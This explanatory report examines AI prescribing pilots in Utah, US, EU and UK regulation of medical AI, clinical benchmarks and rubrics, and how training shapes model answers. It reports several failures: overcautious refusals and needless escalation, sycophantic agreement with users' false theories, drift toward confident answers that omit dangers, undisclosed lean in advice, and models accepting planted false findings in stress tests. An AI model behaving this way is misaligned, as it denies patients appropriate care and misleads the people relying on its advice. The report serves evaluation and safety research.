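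The patient proves their identity and names the drug. The chatbot looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects and changes in health, and can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose. Its list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

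In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, although some early reports described prescriptions without doctors. This was still the case in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the second phase, the system may send renewals directly to a pharmacist. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026. Any continuation needs a new decision, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

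Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians approved. When the system declined to renew, the reviewers considered its decision overly cautious in 31% of cases.

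These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, judging recommendations the system had already made, so part of the 91% may reflect deference. The 97% could hardly have been lower than the 91%, because a renewal counts if either physician approves it. In a better test, physicians would decide without seeing the recommendation, and the researchers would deliberately include some wrong recommendations. Utah's office has begun an independent review.

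The threshold for dropping the physician's approval needs the same scrutiny. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total. It must now complete 250 for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase, and the office must still agree. This is a clear improvement, since renewing blood pressure tablets 250 times shows little about how safely the system renews blood thinners. But even if none of the 250 renewals contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, or roughly one in 80, at 95% confidence. In the second phase, the company plans to check 10% of cases.

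Critics also object that the system relies on pharmacy dispensing records, which do not show kidney function, blood pressure or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information than this. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription in an emergency using the dispensing history alone, and covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, an emergency doctor examines them, and a full medical record helps most with long-term disease.

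The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to link their records or take a free telehealth appointment. It relied on the drug list to contain the risk, then found that the list needed changes. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital have since come off the list. For blood thinners, the office proposed asking about bleeding before every renewal, sending any positive answer to a physician, and requiring a physician visit at about day 90.

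Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose app scans a user's face, grades their acne and writes a first prescription from a list of eight creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The drugs' likely side effects are mild, such as redness and peeling, as the company's chief executive argues, but the app could also do harm by treating another condition as acne.

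### Who should decide

One argument for keeping a human as the decider is that a person can notice signs of a problem. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, explains that a patient who comes in for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. A person can also explain the decision and face criticism for it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) quotes the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans".

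Gitau supports the principle but also gives the main reason to doubt it. Pathologists do demanding work under time pressure, and a validated system has authority, so the person in charge may stop scrutinising its output. As the system takes over routine cases, that person also loses the practice needed to catch its mistakes. Human decisions can even lower accuracy. The dermatology doctors who used CORA would have been right more often if they had always followed it. A doctor who sees only what the system sees adds little besides a name to hold responsible, so keeping a human in charge makes most sense when that person can learn something the system can't, for example by examining the patient.

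Others accept that some systems now act as experts, and would impose an expert's duties on them. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks the system should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Consistency strongly supports his view, since a person who renewed prescriptions for strangers would need training, a licence and insurance. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license medical AI services. According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a non-profit founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

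Licensing, however, was designed for people. Medical exams can sample a doctor's knowledge because the doctor has also had years of supervised practice, and the threat of losing a livelihood keeps the doctor careful afterwards. Software has neither safeguard, and its maker can replace a version a week after it passes the exam. Bean and colleagues' trial with the public also showed that tests of medical knowledge can be poor predictors of what happens with real users. A licence might even increase deference, because patients could take it to mean that the state vouches for the system.

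Utah's compromise gives the AI no licence, requires each company to insure itself against harm from the system, and puts a licensed physician's name on every prescription. This keeps an identifiable person responsible, although in the later phases the physician may never have seen the prescription. The duties that fit a company (insurance, reporting, a clear obligation to hand over difficult cases) seem more useful than a licence for the AI.

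The most restrictive proposal is to withhold individual advice from people who cannot check it. Bean found that LLMs from 2024 helped patients no more than other sources did, so on that evidence patients would lose little. Withholding advice would also prevent the worst outcome for the chest-pain patient, which is confident reassurance that nobody else reviews.

But many of these patients have no one else to ask. The state's office cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. And the patient with chest pain badly needs individual advice to go to hospital, so a chatbot that gave only general facts about chest pain would fail them too.

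A narrower rule would let the system tell people to seek care but never tell them that they can safely wait. The rarer serious illness is among people with a given symptom, the more unnecessary visits this rule would cause for each serious case found. In the earlier invented example, one in five people with the symptoms had something serious, so sending all 100 to hospital would mean 80 unnecessary visits to find 20 serious cases. Many people would accept that. For a runny nose, which rarely has a serious cause, the same rule would fill waiting rooms with almost no benefit, and users would soon learn to ignore the advice.

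### The American test

US law asks something close to the second and third of the four questions. Software for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. To escape the device rules, software must meet all four of these criteria:

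1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

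For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. An LLM that cites a guideline for each recommendation might satisfy part of this, but its maker may not be able to describe the data behind a general-purpose model well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington complains about the lack of guidance on AI.

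This test concerns what the maker intends and what the professional is able to do, but it does not require proof that professionals actually review anything. A product could therefore pass the test even if most of its users deferred to it. CORA showed its sources, yet doctors who thought a source supported its wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, and a wrong-advice trial would be the obvious way to test this.

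Urgency is enough for a tool to fail the test, because FDA considers a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. The direct evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from pathologists who relied more on an AI under a time limit, but the rule rightly errs on the side of caution. A tool that suggests causes of a months-long cough could therefore stay outside the device rules, while the same tool for sudden chest pain probably could not. FDA has not defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many kinds of care.

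The exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. Such software meets the definition of a device, although under other policies FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. American law is thus strictest for the users who are least able to check the advice, but FDA has so far been rather lenient in enforcing it. The agency says it has authorised no AI chatbot and intends to take a restrained approach, according to an Associated Press report relayed by The Insider.

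Both Utah products look like devices under the guidance's wording. Nolla's app analyses photographs for a medical purpose, which fails the first criterion, and Doctronic's system will replace a professional's judgement once it sends out renewals on its own. The state's waiver covers only state law. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

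### One tool in six versions

Small changes can move a product into a different category. FDA gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The second and third rows below are FDA's variations on this example, and the last three follow from its criteria.

| Version | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
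| Estimates future risk for a clinician to consider | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The clinician can review the basis |
| Estimates risk in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Adds genetic data with no established relevance | Device | The input lacks accepted support |
| Adds the trace from a heart monitor | Device | The software analyses a signal |
| Hides its inputs and test results | Device | The clinician cannot review the basis |
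| Gives the estimate to the patient | Device | The user is not a professional |

The last change might need only a different sentence on the website, with no new code. For the same reason, marketing also matters for low-risk products. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that makers of wellness products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. A weight-tracking app may stay outside the device rules until its maker advertises that it detects heart failure.

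### Europe and Britain

The EU and the UK also start from what the maker says about a product. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product's intended purpose is the use its maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in the clinical evaluation, and in promotional or sales material. Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, it is the use described on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. Because advertising counts in both, a developer cannot safely promise diagnosis in an advertisement and rule it out in the small print.

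A developer that promises nothing medical is in a much stronger legal position, even if millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms. The weakness of intended purpose as a test is that it classifies a system mostly by what its maker claims, whereas deference depends on what users do. New European Commission guidance may narrow this gap in one respect. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the guidance allows the AI in a regulated product to be classed as "high-risk" because of its realistic failure modes, not only its stated purpose.

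Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially one that makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance, since even the trained doctors in Lahore scored lower when the advice they received contained errors.

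These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, published in July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the law firm CMS, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second date was previously 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A hospital that buys an AI adviser before they apply will have to write its own oversight requirements into the contract.

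### Titles, terms and advertisements

Some laws regulate the titles an AI system may use. California has long reserved certain professional titles for people who have shown their competence. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a reserved term in its advertising or functionality, which would include the chatbot's own messages. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can seek a court order to stop it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

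A chatbot that introduces itself as a registered nurse would break this law. If its developer deleted the title, it could give the same advice without breaking it, because the law covers only the claim to a licence, not the quality of the advice. Experiments are needed to answer the separate question of whether a chatbot's name changes how far users defer to it.

Harder cases lie in between. *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, in The Western Journal, quotes Nolla's founder calling his product the "first ever end-to-end AI doctor". Nolla's pilot is in Utah, so the California law does not apply to it. If it did, the term "AI doctor" would hardly suggest that a human was giving the advice, but it might still imply a licence, and a board or a court would have to decide whether it did.

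Terms of use often conflict with the advertising. One of Doctronic's founders called its system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the company has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the system to a physician's standard. Yet in its terms of service, according to the May memorandum from Utah's office, the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

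OpenAI's marketing contrasts less sharply with its terms, which rule out diagnosis and treatment. Such terms can fairly be defended for a general chatbot, because it cannot examine anyone and the company is right to tell users so. That defence does not work for Doctronic's renewals, where the system's recommendation leads to a prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and, for renewals, dropping the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lifting the cap on claims. Its agreements now prohibit companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. The prohibition does not apply to developers whose chatbots give advice that doesn't require a state waiver.

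## Writing down what clinical judgement requires of an answer

Anyone testing a system's advice must first decide what a good answer contains. Doctronic's insurance holds its system to a physician's standard, but two people judging the same answer by that standard could easily disagree. Test designers therefore break clinical judgement down into criteria that a marker can check one at a time, such as "tells the patient to get medical help today". The hard part is choosing the criteria and weighting them.

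### Seven requirements

Clinical judgement involves at least seven things. The table turns each into a criterion for the chest-pain patient.

| Requirement | What a good answer does for this patient |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Asks how suddenly the breathlessness began, and about leg swelling, recent surgery and long journeys |
| Rule out dangerous causes | Names pulmonary embolism and says that only an examination and tests can exclude it |
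| Weigh the harms of acting and not acting | Compares a wasted hospital visit with the danger of an untreated clot |
| State uncertainty | Says that a strained muscle is likely but not certain |
| Respect the patient's wishes | Asks what makes the patient reluctant to go to hospital, if they are |
| Stay within scope | Does not claim to have examined the patient or tell them to stop a prescribed medicine |
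| Escalate in time | Puts the advice to get assessed today at the start of the answer |

These criteria can conflict. Asking ten careful questions before mentioning the hospital delays the most important advice, but a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital immediately won't find out what the patient wants. To resolve such conflicts, the people writing the criteria need to know how likely a dangerous cause has to be before it should determine the advice.

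### How likely a clot has to be

Suppose, with invented values, that urgent assessment brings 50 units of benefit when the patient has a lung clot, mostly by preventing death. When there is no clot, it does 1 unit of harm through the lost day, the bill and the unnecessary tests. If *p* is the probability of a clot, assessment does more good than harm on average when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In general, the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit.

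An adviser might correctly estimate a 70% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a clot. It would get full marks on a test that scores only the top diagnosis, but recommending rest at home would still be bad advice. If 1,000 such patients were sent for urgent assessment, the 50 with a clot would gain 2,500 units in total, while the other 950 would lose 950 in total.

Nobody knows the real values precisely, but the decision depends only on their ratio. When the chance of a clot is 5%, assessment is worthwhile if its benefit is more than 19 times its cost. The patient's circumstances can change that ratio. If a hospital visit would cost an uninsured patient 3 units, the threshold rises to 3/53, or 5.7%. On these numbers the patient could reasonably stay at home, but an adviser that assumes the same cost for everyone makes that choice for them.

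The threshold also shows when to stop asking questions. If the patient says their legs aren't swollen and the chance of a clot falls from 5% to 4%, the advice stays the same. The adviser should ask a question before giving advice only if some answer could change that advice.

Reassurance also has to meet a demanding standard. In the earlier invented example, a patient reassured by the chatbot still had about a 6% chance of something serious. If the same benefit and drawback apply to every serious cause, even a patient who weighs the chatbot's answer properly should go to hospital. To bring that chance below 2%, the chatbot could wrongly reassure only about 6% of people with a serious cause, instead of 20%.

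Real models also show this gap between naming the cause and choosing the action. Cortico (2026), a Canadian health software company, tested 11 LLMs on 250 simulated cases to see whether they escalated dangerous cases, avoided false reassurance and expressed suitable uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro Preview most often included the right diagnosis in its top three (87.2%), but had the lowest safety pass rate (62.4%). GPT-5.2 had the highest safety pass rate (97.6%) and missed only five of 156 urgent cases, but it unnecessarily escalated 71% of routine cases.

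Whether GPT-5.2's caution is a fault depends on how many of its users need urgent care. More than half of Cortico's cases were urgent, so escalating often did little harm there. Among 1,000 members of the public, perhaps five need urgent care. Using the chest-pain values, catching all five would bring 250 units of benefit, while escalating 71% of the other 995 would do about 706 units of harm. The results come from a company's press release about its own preprint, and both models now have successors, but the arithmetic applies to any model that escalates this often.

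### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, and clinicians usually write it. OpenAI developed HealthBench, a widely used set of medical rubrics, with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, they created 5,000 realistic scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench's seven themes include emergencies and handling uncertainty.

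Each scenario has its own criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 in total, with a median of 11 per scenario. Each criterion states one expectation and carries a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A person or another LLM marks each criterion as met or not met. The answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

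In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. In each of its 525 cases, the model has to write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare models. The conversations concern patient care, documentation and medical research. The final score, from 0 to 100, is adjusted for length because a longer answer can gain points simply by covering more. Three or more physicians wrote each rubric and reviewed it over three phases, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*.

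The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians who answered the same questions with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, lower than GPT-5.4. A rubric pools what several physicians would like to see, whereas one physician replying to a colleague leaves a lot unsaid, so the score does not mean that doctors get most of their decisions wrong. OpenAI also built the test, picked cases that were difficult for its own models, and ran the models itself.

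OpenAI has since extended this approach in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026), which presents a test developed with more than 80 mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday conversations.

In June, the company also said that a panel of physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, above those of other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The model also missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for context. Recognising warning signs and asking for context are two of the most important requirements for a patient-facing system. However, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI has not published the results for outside review.

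### What a high total can hide

Suppose that physicians write six criteria for the chest-pain patient, worth 30 points in all, and use them to mark two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a strained muscle or infection as the likeliest cause | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives correct advice on pain relief | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks about recent exertion or injury | 4 | 4 | 0 |
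| Says how long recovery usually takes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Names a possible clot and urges assessment today | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 24 (80%) | 16 (53%) |

Answer A scores higher, although a patient with a clot who follows it could die. Answer B would get that patient to hospital.

The physicians could add a criterion that takes away 10 points for telling the patient that it is safe to stay at home. If Answer A says so, its score drops to 14 points, or 47%, just below Answer B. But if Answer A only describes pain relief and recovery and never mentions hospital, it avoids the penalty and keeps its 80%. A safer rule would fail any answer that leaves out the clot, whatever its total. Such a rule matters even more if a developer also trains a model on the rubric, because the model may otherwise learn to write more answers like A.

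Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tried a different remedy, giving an answer no credit until it meets ten of the 30 equally weighted criteria for its case. They chose ten because physicians who wrote answers to 285 of the test's 2,500 Chinese cases met 10.2 criteria on average. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

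The rule removes credit for a few scattered good points, but it doesn't fix Answer A's problem. An answer that meets 29 criteria but omits the clot would still score 95% under their formula. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights cannot capture how serious an error is, and they leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Another option is to score omissions separately, so that good writing cannot make up for them. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2's answer received the maximum of 4, while four of the five other models received 1. This comparison uses only one answer from each model, so it is weak evidence about the models in general.

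### Severe harm in NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) went further in *First, do NOHARM* by having specialists rate the harm of taking or omitting each possible action. They have since revised the benchmark, and the results here come from the 2026 version.

They started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice about a patient. They picked 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. The team merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249 actions.

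Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means carrying it out could. Ratings from 4 to 6 are for actions whose balance of benefit and harm is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. An LLM compares each system's plan with the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

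Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems' plans, if carried out as written, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than with any of the LLMs. Even the worst system reduced the potential for severe harm by about a third, and the best by more than 90%. This is a good argument for using such systems where patients wait months for a specialist, but not for treating their plans as complete, because a plan with a dangerous gap looks the same as one without it.

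The test is strict in that the grader often counts an action as omitted if the plan only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. It is lenient about severity because all three physicians have to agree, so an omission that only two of them considered severe counts as moderate. The cases were mostly puzzling outpatient problems, so the rates do not carry over to emergencies such as sudden chest pain.

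Another weakness of the overall score is that it weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because 24 mild errors are medically as bad as one severe error. A hospital comparing systems should look first at the rate of severe harm.

It should also test more than one version of each case. Specialists picked ten changes to each case that should have made no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the changed versions, although the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general LLMs.

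Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own plans.

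The main loss in this trial thus came from a low *a*, the share of users' own mistakes that they correct when the system is right. A hospital that worried only about doctors copying the system's errors would miss this loss. Some of the gap may just reflect what physicians left out of their written plans, which the same strict grader marked.

### When clinicians disagree

The specialists who rated NOHARM's actions agreed closely. On actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, their three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. But Wu and colleagues included a case only if every specialist reviewing it approved both the case and the recommended plan. Many real decisions would not get unanimous approval, and whoever writes the criteria then has to choose whose view to follow.

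A majority view is the easiest standard to collect. Suppose seven of ten doctors would send the chest-pain patient to hospital, and three would arrange an appointment and a blood test the same day. A majority vote would count hospital as the right answer and the appointment as a mistake. Gitau, who works on classifying bone marrow cells, argues that such votes hide real uncertainty, because experienced specialists can disagree about a borderline cell without either being simply wrong. He favours soft labels, which would record the split as 70% for hospital and 30% for the appointment.

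Soft labels preserve the disagreement but don't explain it. The three doctors may have noticed something, overlooked something, or given more weight to the burden of a hospital visit. The right answer depends on what the patient wants only in the last case.

Experts publish their reasons for a guideline, so others can challenge those reasons, and a marker can check an answer against the text. However, guidelines typically lack the detail needed for an individual patient's care (*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, 2024). In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose 100 difficult cases and found the guideline recommendation unclear in 74 of them.

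Wang and colleagues therefore used a range of acceptable plans as their standard. Twenty chief physicians from six disciplines wrote six rules for each of 40 cases. They classed 139 of the 240 rules as acceptable and 101 as acceptable only under certain conditions. They also recorded what would rule a plan out, what to do if the preferred treatment proved impossible, and where experts could reasonably disagree. For the chest-pain patient, acceptable plans might include going straight to hospital, or a same-day appointment provided the doctor can arrange tests at once and the patient goes to hospital if they get worse. A week of rest without any assessment would be unacceptable.

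The team then asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies. The physicians met more of the requirements when they used the team's AI system, scoring 66.3 out of 100 compared with 53.4 unaided. Physicians who could only search the same knowledge base scored 61.1, and much of the gain therefore came from access to the information. The score is also somewhat biased towards the system, because strategies earn points for including alternatives and conditions, which the system produces. But physicians also tended to judge higher-scoring strategies acceptable as a whole (a correlation of 0.67), so the score measures more than the system's style.

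Patient outcomes are a poor way to mark a single answer, although they look like the most objective standard because patients care about getting well, not about whether doctors agree. If patients with a 5% chance of a clot are advised to stay at home, about 95 in 100 will have no clot, and the bad advice will seem to have worked. Outcomes become informative only over many patients, when they can reveal a mistake that every expert shares.

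A range of acceptable plans seems best for marking individual answers, with clear guideline rules as limits that no plan may cross. Evaluators can then use outcomes to check whether the range needs changing. This approach takes a lot of expert time (40 cases needed 20 chief physicians), and it does not settle what a court would accept as the legal standard of care.

### Advice that leans one way

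A system can give an acceptable answer in every case and still steer patients toward one option. For example, when a drug and a further test are both reasonable, it may recommend the test every time. A rubric that marks answers one by one would not detect this.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied such a lean in a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital. They randomly chose which patients could use an AI chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot routinely warned against medication, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Doctors then prescribed less medication and ordered more tests for the patients with access. The effects were stronger among doctors who were receptive to patients' input and among those who usually prescribed more.

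Because access was assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot changed the care patients received. It is weaker evidence of why the advice leaned as it did. Chen and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with safeguards that developers build into models to limit their own liability, but other causes, such as the medical texts in the training data, could produce a similar lean.

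The lean may have done some good. Unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and prescriptions fell most among the doctors who prescribed the most. But unnecessary tests cost money and can lead to further unneeded treatment. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied and less likely to follow their doctor's instructions, which is dangerous when the doctor is right. Counts of prescriptions and tests are not enough to determine whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

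In terms of the action threshold, advice like this gives heavy weight to the downsides of drugs and almost none to those of tests, and the patient is not told this. The advice reached doctors through their patients, so it could affect their decisions even if they never used the chatbot or knew about it. A trial that measured only how far doctors defer to AI would therefore have missed this effect.

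Testers can check whether a system is biased for or against a treatment by comparing its errors in both directions. They might take 100 cases in which physicians agree that the patient needs a drug and 100 in which they agree that the patient doesn't. If the system advises against the drug in 30 of the first 100 cases and recommends it in five of the second, it is right 82.5% of the time, but it makes six times as many errors against the drug as for it. For cases with several acceptable plans, testers can count how often the system recommends each one and check whether its choice changes when the patient in the vignette wants something different.

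## Training and instructing the model to meet the standard

A developer who has written down what a good answer contains can use those criteria to train the model or to write its system instructions. Training changes the model itself. System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation and can rewrite in an afternoon. Both methods bring the model's answers closer to the written standard, including any mistakes in it.

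### How ratings become training

Training on clinicians' judgements usually starts with an LLM that can already answer medical questions. Clinicians write good answers to sample questions, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. This works well for tone and layout, but clinicians only have time to write a limited number of answers.

Comparing answers is quicker. The model writes two replies to the patient with chest pain, and a physician picks the better one. After thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them by scoring each answer. In the usual formula, if one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the probability that the physician picks it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). That probability is 73% for a 1-point difference and 88% for a 2-point difference.

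The developer then trains the original model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and the developer adjusts it so that answers that score above the average for that question become more likely and the others less likely. The scores can come from a rubric instead of a reward model.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the chest-pain patient. Two are Answers A and B from the earlier rubric, which score 24 and 16 out of 30. The other two mention the clot but do little else well, and score 12 and 10. The average is 15.5, so Answer A is 8.5 points above it and Answer B only 0.5. Training would push the model strongly towards Answer A, which never mentions the clot. If the rubric instead fails any answer that omits the clot, so Answer A scores 0, the average drops to 9.5 and Answer B has the highest score.

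Training on scores also encourages answers that sound too sure. That rubric gives six points for "this is a strained muscle" and the same six for the more honest "this is probably a strained muscle". A physician comparing two answers may well prefer the more assured one.

One remedy is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right, and to penalise the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is right in 70% of similar cases, the penalty averages 0.25 when it states 90% and 0.21 when it states 70%. The average penalty is smallest when the stated probability matches how often the model is right. But this only works for questions with a known right answer, which diagnoses have far more often than advice does.

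### When the model defers

Training on user ratings can cause a different failure, called sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's mistaken theory. A patient convinced that their pain is muscular may give a better rating to a reply that agrees. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, cites research showing that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above more accurate ones, and that training on such feedback may pass this preference on to the model. *When helpfulness backfires* treats sycophancy in medicine as a conflict between honesty and helpfulness, in which too much weight on helpfulness can lead a model to comply with requests for false information.

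Models are also more likely to accept a false claim when it appears in a clinical document. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar and colleagues tested 20 LLMs on real hospital discharge summaries (each with one invented recommendation added), health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, but almost 47% when it appeared in a hospital note and 9% when it came from Reddit. They were also more likely to agree when the person asking claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation. OpenAI's GPT models did best, while others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims.

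The gap between 47% and 9% probably overstates the effect of the source. Popular myths appear online alongside their rebuttals, so a model may have learned that they are false, but nobody has rebutted a recommendation the researchers had just invented. A fairer comparison would put the same false claim in both sources. The 47% still matters to a hospital, because it would give the model discharge notes to read.

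A small experiment came closer to that comparison. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models as agents, meaning LLMs that can use other software. Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding and answered again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

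Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, gave up 1 of its 13 right answers when the tool contradicted it and 10 of 13 when the supposed radiologist did. Its *r*, the measure used for human users, was 92% with the tool and 23% with the radiologist. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, gave up more than 80% of its right answers in both conditions.

Opus 5 resisted the tool's false findings mostly by ignoring the tool rather than catching its errors, since in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool reported the right finding or the false one. Roy and colleagues also caution that the way the information was delivered changed along with the label. The tool's finding arrived as structured data and only if the model requested it, while the radiologist's claim arrived unprompted as ordinary text, much like a statement from the user. With 13 to 18 usable cases per model, the direction of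 the result is more reliable than its size.

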